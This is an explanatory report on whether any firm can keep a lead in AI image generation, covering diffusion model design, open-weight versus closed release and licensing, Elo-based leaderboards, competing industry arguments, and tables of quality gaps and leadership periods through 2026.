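# Can one firm keep the lead in AI image generation? Open-weight models, add-on control and the case for releasing weights

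## How image generators are built, released and compared

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most current ones can also edit pictures. A user can upload a photograph of an empty auditorium, mark one seat, ask for it to be yellow and get back the same photograph with only that seat changed. The technology reached the general public in 2022, when OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. By November 2026 people were making 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

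Two image generators released in 2022 set a pattern. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and sold access to it. Stability AI put Stable Diffusion online for download, and outsiders soon added their own styles and controls to it. Whether any firm can stay ahead depends partly on how the models work, what a firm gives away when it releases one, and what "ahead" means.

### From noise to a picture

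Stable Diffusion is a large-scale version of latent diffusion, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. Earlier ones worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. The strongest needed the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics chip (GPU) to train, and generating 50,000 images with one took about five days on a high-end GPU. Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation by running the whole process on compressed versions of images.

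An autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, compresses the images. The encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a small grid of numbers, $z = E(x)$, called the latent, and the decoder $D$ turns the latent back into an image, so that $D(z) \approx x$. Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64, according to *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023). The diffusion network then has 64 times fewer positions to process, and most of what the encoder discards is fine detail that people hardly notice.

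Training works by spoiling latents on purpose. The training program takes the latent of a real picture, $z_0$, draws a grid of random numbers $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution, and mixes the two. The standard recipe, which Shen, Zhang and colleagues give in *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025), is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $t$ counts the noise steps and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. A small $t$ gives a slightly grainy latent; a large one gives almost pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the picture's caption $c$, and has to work out which noise went in. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared error

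$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

over a very large number of captioned pictures. For Stable Diffusion these came from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion.

The network uses the caption through a mechanism called cross-attention. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers. At several layers, the network computes how relevant each word is to each position in the picture and passes information from the words to that position in proportion to their relevance. As a result, a prompt affects some regions of a picture more than others.

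To make a picture, the program starts with a latent made of random numbers. The network estimates the noise in it, using the prompt as a guide. The program subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner latent back in. Standard models repeat this 20 to 50 times, and versions built for speed need as few as one to four repetitions. The decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same prompt produces a different picture on each run.

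Most newer downloadable models keep this outline but change the parts. A University of Virginia guide (2026) describes two changes. First, developers have largely replaced the U-Net, a noise-predicting network that shrinks the grid and then enlarges it again, with a transformer, the design behind language models. Second, many have adopted flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction to move in, so that a noisy latent follows a nearly straight path to a finished one in fewer steps. Shen and colleagues treat flow matching and the older method as two ways of writing down the same process, so the change is smaller than the new name suggests.

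Token prediction is a bigger departure. The model treats a picture as a sequence of small coded pieces, or tokens, and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Janus-Pro, from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, works this way. OpenAI has built its GPT Image models into the GPT architecture, which makes them multimodal, meaning that one model with a large language model at its core handles both text and images.

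### Weights, base models and adapters

A network's weights are the numbers that store what it learns in training. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs, the German firm behind the FLUX models, published the weights of an image generator. According to the firm's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the model has 5.6 billion weights, which take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a reduced-precision version runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who has the file can run the model without asking its maker, or fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own examples.

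A base model is a large general model that others build on in this way. FLUX 3 Image Klein therefore comes in a slower base version meant for fine-tuning and a faster version meant for everyday generation.

Fine-tuning all the weights produces a new copy of the model. An adapter is a small extra set of weights, trained to change what the base model does and shared as a separate file, which leaves the base model unchanged. The most common type is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a style, a person or an object to what a base model can produce by training two thin matrices whose product adds a correction to the original weights. A typical LoRA is 10 to 100 megabytes, according to the University of Virginia guide, which is at most about a hundredth the size of Klein's generator. ControlNet, the adapter that Zhang and colleagues introduced, makes the model follow a spatial guide such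 as an edge map or a body pose.

### Three forms of release

A closed model stays on its owner's servers. Customers reach it through an app or a paid programming interface (API), usually at a price per picture. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) lists prices of 1.5 cents for a one-megapixel picture in the fast mode and 3 cents in the higher-quality mode. The firm's API price includes the right to use the picture commercially.

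Other models come with downloadable weights that researchers and hobbyists can use for free, but businesses must pay for a commercial licence. In Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025), that licence cost $999 a month for up to 100,000 pictures, or about a cent each at full use, and a cent for each additional picture. The company's non-commercial licence defines commercial use broadly, to include earning revenue with the model, putting it in front of end users, and using it to train other models for commercial purposes.

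Licence terms vary. Under Stability AI's *Select a license*, the company's recent image models are free to anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue, while larger businesses need a paid contract. Some licences also treat the pictures differently from the model. According to invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026), a guide from a video-software vendor, users of FLUX.2 dev may sell the pictures they make on their own machines but may not run the model as part of a commercial service. The licence for Ideogram 4's downloadable weights allows neither.

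Permissive licences impose few conditions. The usual one is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, commercially or not, without a fee. One firm may use all three forms of release at once, even within a single model family. Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026) lists the smaller FLUX.2 klein model, with 4 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 and the larger, with 9 billion, under the non-commercial licence. Other FLUX.2 models have been available only through the API. "Open-weight" therefore means only that people can download the weights, whatever the licence allows them to do with them.

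### The firms

Ten firms matter most to the question of who leads. OpenAI sells closed image models inside ChatGPT and through its API; the current version is GPT-Image-2.6. Google's image models, called Nano Banana, are closed and belong to its Gemini family of multimodal models. Microsoft has built its own closed line, MAI-Image, since late 2025. Midjourney, a small independent company, sells subscriptions to closed models through its own service. In late September 2026, the *Text to Image Leaderboard* from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis listed no API for any Midjourney model.

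Stability AI, based in London, became known for Stable Diffusion and still publishes weights, though the newest image model whose weights it has published dates from October 2024. Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024 with a team that had worked on latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion, and has since raised more than $450 million (movetheneedle.news, *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation*, 2026). Ideogram, a Canadian start-up known for legible text in its images, first published weights in June 2026, under non-commercial terms.

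The other three are Chinese. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, publishes the weights of some of its Qwen-Image and Z-Image models and sells others, including Qwen-Image-3.0, only through an API. ByteDance, which created TikTok, keeps its main image line, Seedream, closed. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published the weights of HunyuanImage 3.0 in September 2025, but Artificial Analysis does not mark the newer 3.5 preview as open-weight.

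### Three kinds of lead

A firm can lead in image quality, in the number of people who use its models, or in the revenue it earns from them, and can lead in one without leading in the others.

A model can rank low on quality and still be widely used, because people build habits and tools around it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, ranked last of 165 models in Artificial Analysis' ranking of September 2026, yet according to the University of Virginia guide it has the largest collection of fine-tuned versions, LoRAs and ControlNets ever built. Use is also hard to assign to one firm, since many people reach a model through another company's product. Black Forest Labs names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that build on its models, and it reported in June 2026 that FLUX had made more than 51 million pictures on the design platform Envato, roughly a quarter of all pictures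 generated there.

Revenue depends on price as well as volume. In late September 2026 OpenAI charged about $211 per thousand pictures for its top-rated model at the highest setting, and Microsoft charged about $39 for its best, so Microsoft would have had to sell more than five times as many for the same revenue. A firm that gives weights away can earn money in other ways. *Black Forest Labs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes income from commercial licences and from customers who would rather pay for hosted generation than run the model themselves.

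### Scoring quality by votes

No instrument measures the quality of a picture, so the leaderboards ask people. A voter sees two pictures by unnamed models and picks the better one. When Artificial Analysis launched its ranking in 2024 it had collected over 45,000 such choices, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. From the votes it computes an Elo rating for each model, a method borrowed from chess. Only the gap between two ratings carries meaning, and it converts into the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win:

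$$\text{expected win share} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\text{gap}/400}}$$

With no gap, each model wins 50% of comparisons. With a gap of 100 points, the stronger model wins $1/(1+10^{-0.25})$, or about 64%, so the weaker model still wins more than one comparison in three. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger model wins about 91%.

Ratings from different dates or leaderboards cannot be compared directly, because the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis has moved its starting point, so the fall in GPT Image 2's rating from 1339 in June 2026, when it ranked first, to 1171 in September does not mean its pictures got worse. Each rating also has a margin of error, typically about 9 points either way in September, when the top two models, both OpenAI's, were only 6 points apart and so effectively tied.

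Black Forest Labs put FLUX 3 Image Klein first among the models it tested, but it ran the vote itself and chose the competing models, so the result is weaker evidence than an outside ranking. An overall rating also averages over every kind of prompt, so it may be of little help to a designer who needs clean lettering or a figure in one exact pose. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that the model gained 79 points overall over the previous version on Arena, another voting site, and 91 points for pictures that contain text.

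## Three answers to whether a lead can be kept

OpenAI's models held the top two places for image quality in late September 2026. People who follow the field disagree about how long any firm can keep such a lead and how much it is worth. Some expect outsiders who build on downloadable models to overtake the firms that keep theirs private. Others expect the few companies with very large multimodal models to pull away. A third group thinks leading matters less than it seems, because businesses that make many pictures use many models.

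### Open ecosystems overtake

In spring 2023 a Google researcher wrote an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. After the memo was posted on a public Discord server, Patel and Ahmad (2023) verified it and republished it on 4 May in the newsletter SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The memo is mostly about language models, but the researcher used image generation as a precedent, claiming that what they feared for Google's chatbots had already happened to OpenAI's DALL-E.

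The researcher says Stable Diffusion took off because anyone could get a model good enough to be worth improving, and LoRA gave them an inexpensive way to improve it. People then built the model into products, opened marketplaces and wrote user interfaces for it. According to the researcher, none of this happened with DALL-E, whose weights OpenAI kept private. The researcher called the outcome "rapid domination in terms of cultural impact". That claim is about users and attention, and the memo does not compare the two models' pictures.

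By May 2023 the same thing seemed to be happening with text. Meta had launched its language model LLaMA on 24 February, and the weights leaked about a week later. On 13 March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version that followed instructions. On 30 March a group from several universities released Vicuna, which cost about $300 to train. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) gives the figures from the memo's chart, in which GPT-4 judged the models' answers and ChatGPT's score was set at 100%. LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76% and Vicuna 92%, one point behind Google's chatbot, Bard. The researcher thought the scoring method suspect but the improvement real.

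Cheap fine-tuning carries most of the argument. A LoRA for one of the popular model sizes cost about $100 and usually took less than a day to train, so almost anyone with an idea could make one and pass it round. LoRAs also stack. The correction $B_iA_i$ that each one makes from its two thin matrices has a low rank $r_i$, meaning that it can shift the weights in only a few independent directions. The sum of many corrections,

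$$\Delta W = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_nA_n,$$

does not share that limit. Its rank can reach $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$, so a hundred corrections of rank 8 can add up to a change of rank 800. One contributor teaches a model to follow instructions, another adds dialogue on top, someone else adds the use of tools, and nobody ever pays for a full training run. The algebra shows only that the total change can be large. It works best when each contributor trains on top of the last one's result, and LoRAs that strangers train separately may spoil each other.

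A laboratory that trains a new large model from scratch discards the old model's training and everything people have added to it. Willison, a software developer who found the memo persuasive on the day it appeared, concluded that being able to pay for such training was much less of an advantage than people had thought. But open-weight developers lose the same things whenever they change base models. For instance, the many add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5 do not work with the newer designs.

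The researcher also argued that universities and hobbyists all over the world were trying many ideas, while one company could try only a few. Small models that people could retrain in a day would improve faster than large models that take months to retrain, and would eventually make up for their smaller size. Many of the people training image models, for anime or for landscapes, were also the ones using them, and knew what they wanted better than any laboratory could. Secrecy would not help Google either, because its researchers kept leaving for rivals and took what they knew with them.

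Departures of that kind have continued. In August 2026, Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving to start a company, and three other senior Google researchers were going too, according to *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026). Their move to another private firm spreads knowledge among companies but puts no weights online.

The researcher therefore advised Google to publish the weights of small versions of its models, make it easy for outsiders to connect their own tools, and accept some loss of control, since it could not "both drive innovation and control it". The example to follow was Meta, which could use outside work in its own products for free because most of that work used LLaMA's architecture. Google had gained in much the same way from owning Chrome and Android. The researcher thought that the firm that owns the platform others build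 on ends up better placed than the firm with the best model. The researcher also thought that OpenAI was making the same mistake as Google and would fall behind open alternatives unless it changed course.

Patel and Ahmad published the memo but wrote in their preface that they disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they had asked. They left their reasons for a separate article. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, also disagreed, in a July 2023 episode of the podcast Decoder, *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle* (2023). According to The Verge's report of the interview, *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real*, he thought the memo was genuine but had not read it in detail. He argued that Google's researchers had produced many of the field's breakthroughs, and he expected them to produce the next ones. This does not quite answer the researcher who wrote the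 memo, who had granted that Google's models were still slightly better and doubted only that Google could stop others from catching up.

The forecast about revenue depends on free alternatives being "comparable in quality", because the researcher wrote that people will not pay for a restricted model when they are. The researcher expected history to repeat itself with language models, but the record since then is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable and open-weight ones as more competitive than ever. Yet Li and Moore (2026) report in *The State of Generative Media 2026* that, three years after the memo, 89% of business spending on language models goes to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

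### Firms with large multimodal models pull away

Until early 2025 ChatGPT did not draw its own pictures. When a user asked for one, the language model wrote a prompt and sent it to a separate image generator, which lacked the language model's understanding of the request. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, gave an example in *No elephants*, a March 2025 post on One Useful Thing. If a user asks for a room with no elephants in it, with notes on the picture explaining why there could be none, the generator receives a prompt that contains the word "elephant" several times, so it adds elephants. In the systems that Google and OpenAI had just released, the language model makes the picture itself.

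OpenAI made the same argument for its own product. It wrote in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that image generation "should be a primary capability of our language models". It had trained the model on pictures and text together, so that facts learned from one were available for the other, and the model could draw on the earlier conversation. OpenAI's most concrete claim was that its model could handle prompts naming 10 to 20 objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Mollick's tests supported the general idea but also turned up spelling mistakes, such as "Definc" for "Define" in an infographic about board games, which the model corrected when he asked.

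If the language model does the drawing, then a better language model should draw better. Google's releases follow that logic. The first Nano Banana, from August 2025, was the image version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November, Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* presented a successor that runs on the larger Gemini 3 Pro and uses its reasoning and world knowledge. *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, for developers, adds that the model can look up data through Google Search before it draws. A firm that makes only image models would have to build or rent all of this, while Google had already paid for it to compete in chatbots.

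OpenAI took the same approach in April 2026 with ChatGPT Images 2.0. Its "thinking mode" adds reasoning, live web search and other tools to image generation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the system plans the composition and the position of each element before it produces any pixels. It can return up to eight pictures from one prompt, with the same characters and objects in each. Within 12 hours the model ranked first in every category on Arena. It led Google's Nano Banana 2 by 242 points, the widest margin the site had recorded, which means winning about four in five comparisons between the two.

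Toback (2026), in *A New Top Banana*, a post on a Duke University site, judged that OpenAI had moved a full generation ahead, and credited the change in architecture and above all the reasoning step. This explanation may be right, but OpenAI would not tell reporters whether the model uses diffusion, token prediction or a mixture, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of reasoning from that of more data or computation.

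One comparison between the two modes is public, and it concerns safety. OpenAI gave both the same 3,112 prompts, written to provoke forbidden pictures, and repeated them in thinking mode to get a larger sample. Before any filtering, 22.0% of the pictures made without the reasoning step broke the rules, compared with 6.7% of those made with it, because OpenAI had trained the thinking version to turn a bad request into an acceptable one. The reasoning step can therefore change what a picture contains, but this comparison doesn't show whether it makes ordinary pictures better.

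Distribution is the other half of the case. A firm whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users can offer them a new image model on the day of release. OpenAI did this with Images 2.0, though it kept the thinking mode for paying subscribers. It also put the model into Codex, its coding tool, where developers can generate mock-ups alongside their code. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI now competes with the design platforms Canva and Figma as well as with other image generators. By September, when OpenAI announced the next version in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), users were making more than 3 billion pictures a week.

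Both companies have acted on their own argument. OpenAI set 12 May 2026 as the date for retiring DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and a multimodal model has replaced them. The retired models include the one that the Google researcher had described as the loser of 2022. Google is closing Imagen, its whole line of specialised image models. Its *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gives 17 August 2026 as the earliest shutdown date and lists which Gemini model to use instead. These retirements suggest that the companies believe their argument, but maintaining one line instead of two also saves money, which would be a motive even if the specialised models were just as good.

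All of this explains why a few large companies might leave small ones behind, but it does much less to explain why one of them would stay ahead of the others. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* points out that the reasoning step was already the core feature of Nano Banana Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. According to The Next Web, OpenAI and Google had traded first place by small margins for most of 2026 before ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out.

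Microsoft is a harder case for OpenAI. In early 2025, it used OpenAI's models for almost all image generation in Bing and Copilot. By March 2026, its own model ranked third on Arena, behind Google's and OpenAI's (The Next Web, *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world*, 2026). Microsoft's distribution protected it, but OpenAI lost the work when Bing Image Creator later switched to Microsoft's models by default.

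Ideogram, the Canadian start-up, accepts half of the multimodal case and rejects the rest. In its press release for Ideogram 4.0, the company reports that many in the field had come to believe that specialised image models were obsolete and that general multimodal systems would absorb their work (Ideogram, 2026). It also concedes the point on which the Google researcher's forecast depends, writing that over the previous two years the large closed laboratories had moved ahead in lettering, in following detailed prompts and in realistic pictures, and that the open ecosystem "has not kept pace". For serious advertising work, it says, there was no longer a real choice between open and closed models.

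Ideogram also bets that general multimodal systems will not solve the hardest problems in design just by getting bigger. A designer needs professionally set headlines, a logo in an exact place, a brand's own colours, and a result in separate, editable layers. Ideogram says a model has to be built for these things from the start. Version 4.0 lets users set the position of each element with boxes, without a ControlNet, and a separate tool cuts out the background. Editable text and movable layers were still planned when the company announced the model in June.

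Ideogram was selling a model meant to close the gap it described, which gave it reason to make the gap look wide. In February, Li and Moore had written nearly the opposite, that the open models Flux and Qwen Image Edit closed the quality gap in 2025 faster than anyone expected. OpenAI released Images 2.0 between the two statements, which may explain part of the difference. Ideogram's choice of features still matters, because it built box layout, which add-ons used to provide, into an open-weight base model. If that becomes normal, the outside contributors on whom the 2023 memo's argument depended will have less to add.

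### No single model serves every use

Li and Moore, investors at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), discuss *State of Generative Media* (2026), a report by fal, which rents out access to hundreds of image, video and audio models through one interface. The first finding they report is that businesses using such models in production run a median of 14 different ones. In language models, by contrast, three suppliers take most of the money. Their explanation is that a model can be excellent at photographs, or at anime, and still be the wrong tool for removing a background.

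Li and Moore conclude that the unit of work in production is the workflow, not the model. A developer generates a picture, removes the background, enlarges it, changes the colours and applies a LoRA to keep the brand's style, often with a different model at each step. On this view, a firm that leads on generation quality supplies one step, and its customer can replace its model when a better one comes out. The games platform Layer, one of fal's examples, offers new models to game studios within 24 hours of their release.

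Cost also favors using different models for different jobs. A shop that needs a hundred thousand product thumbnails wants a fast, cheap model, because nobody looks closely at any one of them and the cost of each adds up. The same shop may pay for the best model available for the main picture in an advertising campaign. Li and Moore suggest Flux for the thumbnails and Nano Banana Pro for the campaign. Another of fal's examples, the marketing platform Pimento, got its results by cutting delays rather than seeking the highest quality, because marketers wanted to try dozens of variations quickly before polishing any.

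fal goes further and declares the multimodal forecast wrong. People had predicted "omni models" that could generate everything, according to its co-founder Gorkem Yurtseven, but in practice each special task needs a model with its own weights: "The best upscaling model is just doing upscaling". The company also expects improvement in the large models to slow as they approach their limits. Access to a good model would then be a commodity, and the lasting advantage would belong to whoever is best at putting the models to work.

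Both parties have a financial interest in that outcome. fal makes money from customers who want many models without dealing with each maker separately, so it would have little to sell if one model did everything. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both fal and Black Forest Labs. The article calls fal "our friends" without mentioning a stake, and it recommends Black Forest Labs' Flux for thumbnails. Li and Moore are also quoted in the report they discuss, so their article is not a second, independent finding.

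The figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. fal's median of 14 covers video, audio, speech and 3D as well as images, and a company making a short film would need several models even if one image generator were best at everything. Li and Moore also write that 58% of organisations named cost as their primary criterion in choosing model infrastructure. But the shares for the five criteria in fal's table add up to 219%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one, and the question was about where to run models, not which to run. On the choice of model, Artificial Analysis' *State of Generative Media Survey Report 2025* (2025), which fal supported, found that quality came first for both individuals and organisations. That fits the many-models view only if "quality" means quality at the task in hand rather than position in a general ranking.

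Some support comes from people with less to gain. In the Google forum thread *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026), a developer complained that the Gemini model Google had recommended in place of Imagen did not appear to accept masks, which mark the exact part of a picture to change. Another developer in the same position planned to move to a Flux model made for filling in masked areas. Both cared about one function and seemed indifferent to rankings. Two posts are only an illustration of how a firm can lose customers by replacing a specialised tool with a model that has better overall scores.

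Microsoft agrees with this view on one point. In *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*, Microsoft AI explained why it had picked its own model. It wrote that leaderboards are useful but that "the proof lies in serving users in real product use cases", and that it weighs speed and efficiency along with quality when it picks a model for a product.

The case for many models weakens each time a leading model can do another step well, because customers can then drop a specialised model from their chain. Li and Moore's chain from February included a separate step for removing the background and a LoRA to keep the style consistent. OpenAI's September release handles transparent backgrounds, changes one element without altering the rest, and keeps a subject consistent over a long series of edits. Customers who need an exact product colour, or their own data inside the model, may still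 want the longer chain, and Li and Moore give these needs as the main reason businesses turn to open models.

### Five points of disagreement

- How long have firms kept a lead in image quality, and are those leads getting longer or shorter?
- What do ControlNet and other add-ons let people do that a prompt cannot, and could anyone make them without the weights?
- Have the leading closed models absorbed those functions, or only the easy part of them?
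- What does it cost a rival to catch up with the best model?
- Who ends up with the users and the revenue: the firm with the best model, the firm with the most popular weights, or the firm that owns the app?

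## How long leads in quality have lasted

Since December 2023 five firms have held first place for image quality, none of them for more than eight months in a row so far, and no open-weight model has been the best available. These findings come from ratings that Artificial Analysis published on 29 September 2026. The ratings put every model on one scale and give its release month, so a reader can work out which model was best at any earlier date. The votes are recent, however, so they show how people in 2026 judge the older models' pictures, which may differ from what people thought when those models came out.

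The snapshot is a poor guide to the time before December 2023, because the oldest Midjourney model in it is version 6, released that month. Without the earlier versions, open-weight models appear to do very well. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from December 2022, is tied with DALL-E 2, at 548 to 542. Stable Diffusion XL, from July 2023, rates 677 and would beat DALL-E 2 in more than two comparisons out of three. By these ratings, when the Google researcher wrote about Stable Diffusion's popularity in spring 2023, its pictures were at least as good as DALL-E's. That changed in September 2023, when OpenAI released DALL-E 3, which rates 776.

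### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The table lists the best closed model and the best open-weight model at eight dates, with their ratings in the September 2026 snapshot. The last column is the share of comparisons the closed model should win.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Expected win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Midjourney v6, 874 | Stable Diffusion XL, 677 | 197 | 76% |
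| February 2024 | Midjourney v6, 874 | Playground v2.5, 776 | 98 | 64% |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 pro, 890 | FLUX.1 dev, 841 | 49 | 57% |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1, 1010 | Infinity 8B, 874 | 136 | 69% |
| September 2025 | Seedream 4.0, 1028 | HunyuanImage 3.0, 944 | 84 | 62% |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro, 1100 | FLUX.2 dev, 1000 | 100 | 64% |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2, 1171 | FLUX.2 dev, 1000 | 171 | 73% |
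| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5, 1195 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1035 | 160 | 72% |

The gap between the best open-weight and closed models has not shrunk steadily, and whether it has shrunk at all depends on the starting date. From December 2023 to September 2026, the best open-weight rating rose by 358 points and the best closed rating by 321, so the gap shrank by 37. Counting from August 2024, the best open-weight rating rose by only 194 points and the best closed rating by 305, and the gap more than tripled.

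The gap was narrowest, at 41 points, in February and March 2025. Infinity 8B, a ByteDance model with downloadable weights, had just come out, and the best closed model was Google's Imagen 3, rated 915. The gap widened to 136 points in April, when OpenAI released GPT Image 1. Three releases account for 214 of the 305 points the closed side has gained since August 2024. Each beat the previous leader by a wide margin, GPT Image 1 by 95 points, Nano Banana Pro by 72 and GPT Image 2 by 47. All three are multimodal models from OpenAI or Google, which fits the view that firms with large multimodal models are pulling away.

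The small gap of August 2024 is also less encouraging for open-weight developers than it looks. According to *Out of the Black Forest*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, Black Forest Labs made FLUX.1 dev by distillation from its own closed model, FLUX.1 pro, and let people download it for non-commercial use. The gap was small because the leading firm chose to publish a slightly weaker copy of its best model, not because outsiders had caught up.

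A second leaderboard shows a gap of about the same size. On 16 December 2025, LMArena's (now Arena's) *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) listed an OpenAI model first at 1264 and the highest-rated open-weight model, from Tencent, at 1152, a gap of 112 points. The gap in the Artificial Analysis ratings was 105 points that month, although the highest-rated open-weight model there was a different one.

The gap is wider for a business that needs a permissive licence. On that December board, the best model under Apache 2.0 came from Alibaba and scored 1066, which was 198 points behind OpenAI. Alibaba then published Qwen-Image-2512 under the same licence. It scored 1136, or 130 points below first place, in the copy of the Arena rankings on CodeSOTA's *AI Image Generation Arena* (2025).

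### How many months behind

A gap in rating points is easier to understand as a length of time. The next table lists each open-weight model that was rated higher than all earlier ones, along with the first closed model that had already reached the same rating.

| Open-weight model | Released | Rating | First closed model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | February 2024 | 776 | DALL-E 3, September 2023 | 5 |
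| FLUX.1 dev | August 2024 | 841 | Midjourney v6, December 2023 | 8 |
| Infinity 8B | February 2025 | 874 | Midjourney v6, December 2023 | 14 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 888 | FLUX.1 pro, August 2024 | 12 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | 944 | GPT Image 1, April 2025 | 5 |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 1000 | GPT Image 1, April 2025 | 7 |
| Ideogram 4.0 | June 2026 | 1011 | Seedream 4.0, September 2025 | 9 |
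| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 1035 | Nano Banana Pro, November 2025 | 10 |

The lag has ranged from 5 to 14 months, with a median of 8.5, and it was no shorter in 2026 than in 2024.

A firm with a new closed model would instead want to know how long it will be until anyone can download one as good. That gap is usually longer. GPT Image 1 came out in April 2025, and no open-weight model reached its rating until Ideogram 4.0 in June 2026, 14 months later. The gap was also 14 months for Midjourney v6, 13 for FLUX.1 pro, 12 for Seedream 4.0 and nine for Imagen 3. No open-weight model in the September snapshot had reached the rating of Nano Banana Pro, which was then ten months old.

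These lags are sensitive to small differences in ratings. Ideogram 4.0 rates one point above GPT Image 1, well within the margin of error. If the two are treated as tied, Ideogram's lag is 14 months instead of nine.

A bigger problem is that the ratings change over time. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated the agentic version of Nvidia's Cosmos3, then the best open-weight model, 109 points below GPT Image 2. In September, the gap was 178 points. Moving the starting point of the scale would have lowered both ratings equally, so the votes, or the way Artificial Analysis turned them into ratings, must also have changed. The first closed model to match Cosmos3 was GPT Image 1.5 on the June ratings, a lag of five months, but GPT Image 1 on the September ratings, a lag of 13 months.

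The lags are therefore more uncertain than the stated margins of about 9 points suggest, and the same model can correctly be described as "well under a year" or "more than a year" behind. But in both snapshots a closed model was clearly ahead.

### Who has held first place

The lead among the closed models has changed often. The next table uses the September snapshot again and counts each model as the leader from the month of its release until a higher-rated one came out.

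| In first place | Model | Firm | Rating | Points above the previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to August 2024 | Midjourney v6 | Midjourney | 874 | 98 |
| August to December 2024 | FLUX.1 pro and its successors | Black Forest Labs | 890 to 893 | 16 |
| December 2024 to April 2025 | Imagen 3 | Google | 915 | 22 |
| April to September 2025 | GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 1010 | 95 |
| September to November 2025 | Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 1028 | 18 |
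| November to December 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Google | 1100 | 72 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 1105 | 5 |
| February to April 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1124 | 19 |
| From April 2026 | GPT Image 2, then 2.5 | OpenAI | 1171, then 1195 | 47 |

Reports from the time, where they exist, agree with the table. Midjourney v6 was first when Artificial Analysis opened its ranking in 2024, only 20 points ahead of Stable Diffusion 3, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*, another DeepLearning.AI article. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* confirms that Nano Banana Pro topped the same site's rankings for both generating and editing pictures in late 2025.

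Midjourney and Black Forest Labs led in 2024, but neither has been first since. Both sell image models and have no large chatbot business. From April 2025 the lead passed between OpenAI and Google, except for two months when ByteDance held it, and it changed hands more often over time. Four models from three firms took first place between September 2025 and February 2026. One of those changes was effectively a tie, since GPT Image 1.5 rated only 5 points above Nano Banana Pro.

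GPT Image 2 seemed to end this when it entered Arena in April 2026 with a record lead of 242 points over Nano Banana 2. Some of that lead came from where and when people measured it. On 5 May, two weeks after adding the model, Arena updated the model's score to include votes from all the site's users, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). On Artificial Analysis, the same two models were 84 points apart in June and 47 in September, and a 47-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis tests GPT Image 2 at its high setting and Arena tests it at medium, so the difference in settings should have made the lead larger on Artificial Analysis.

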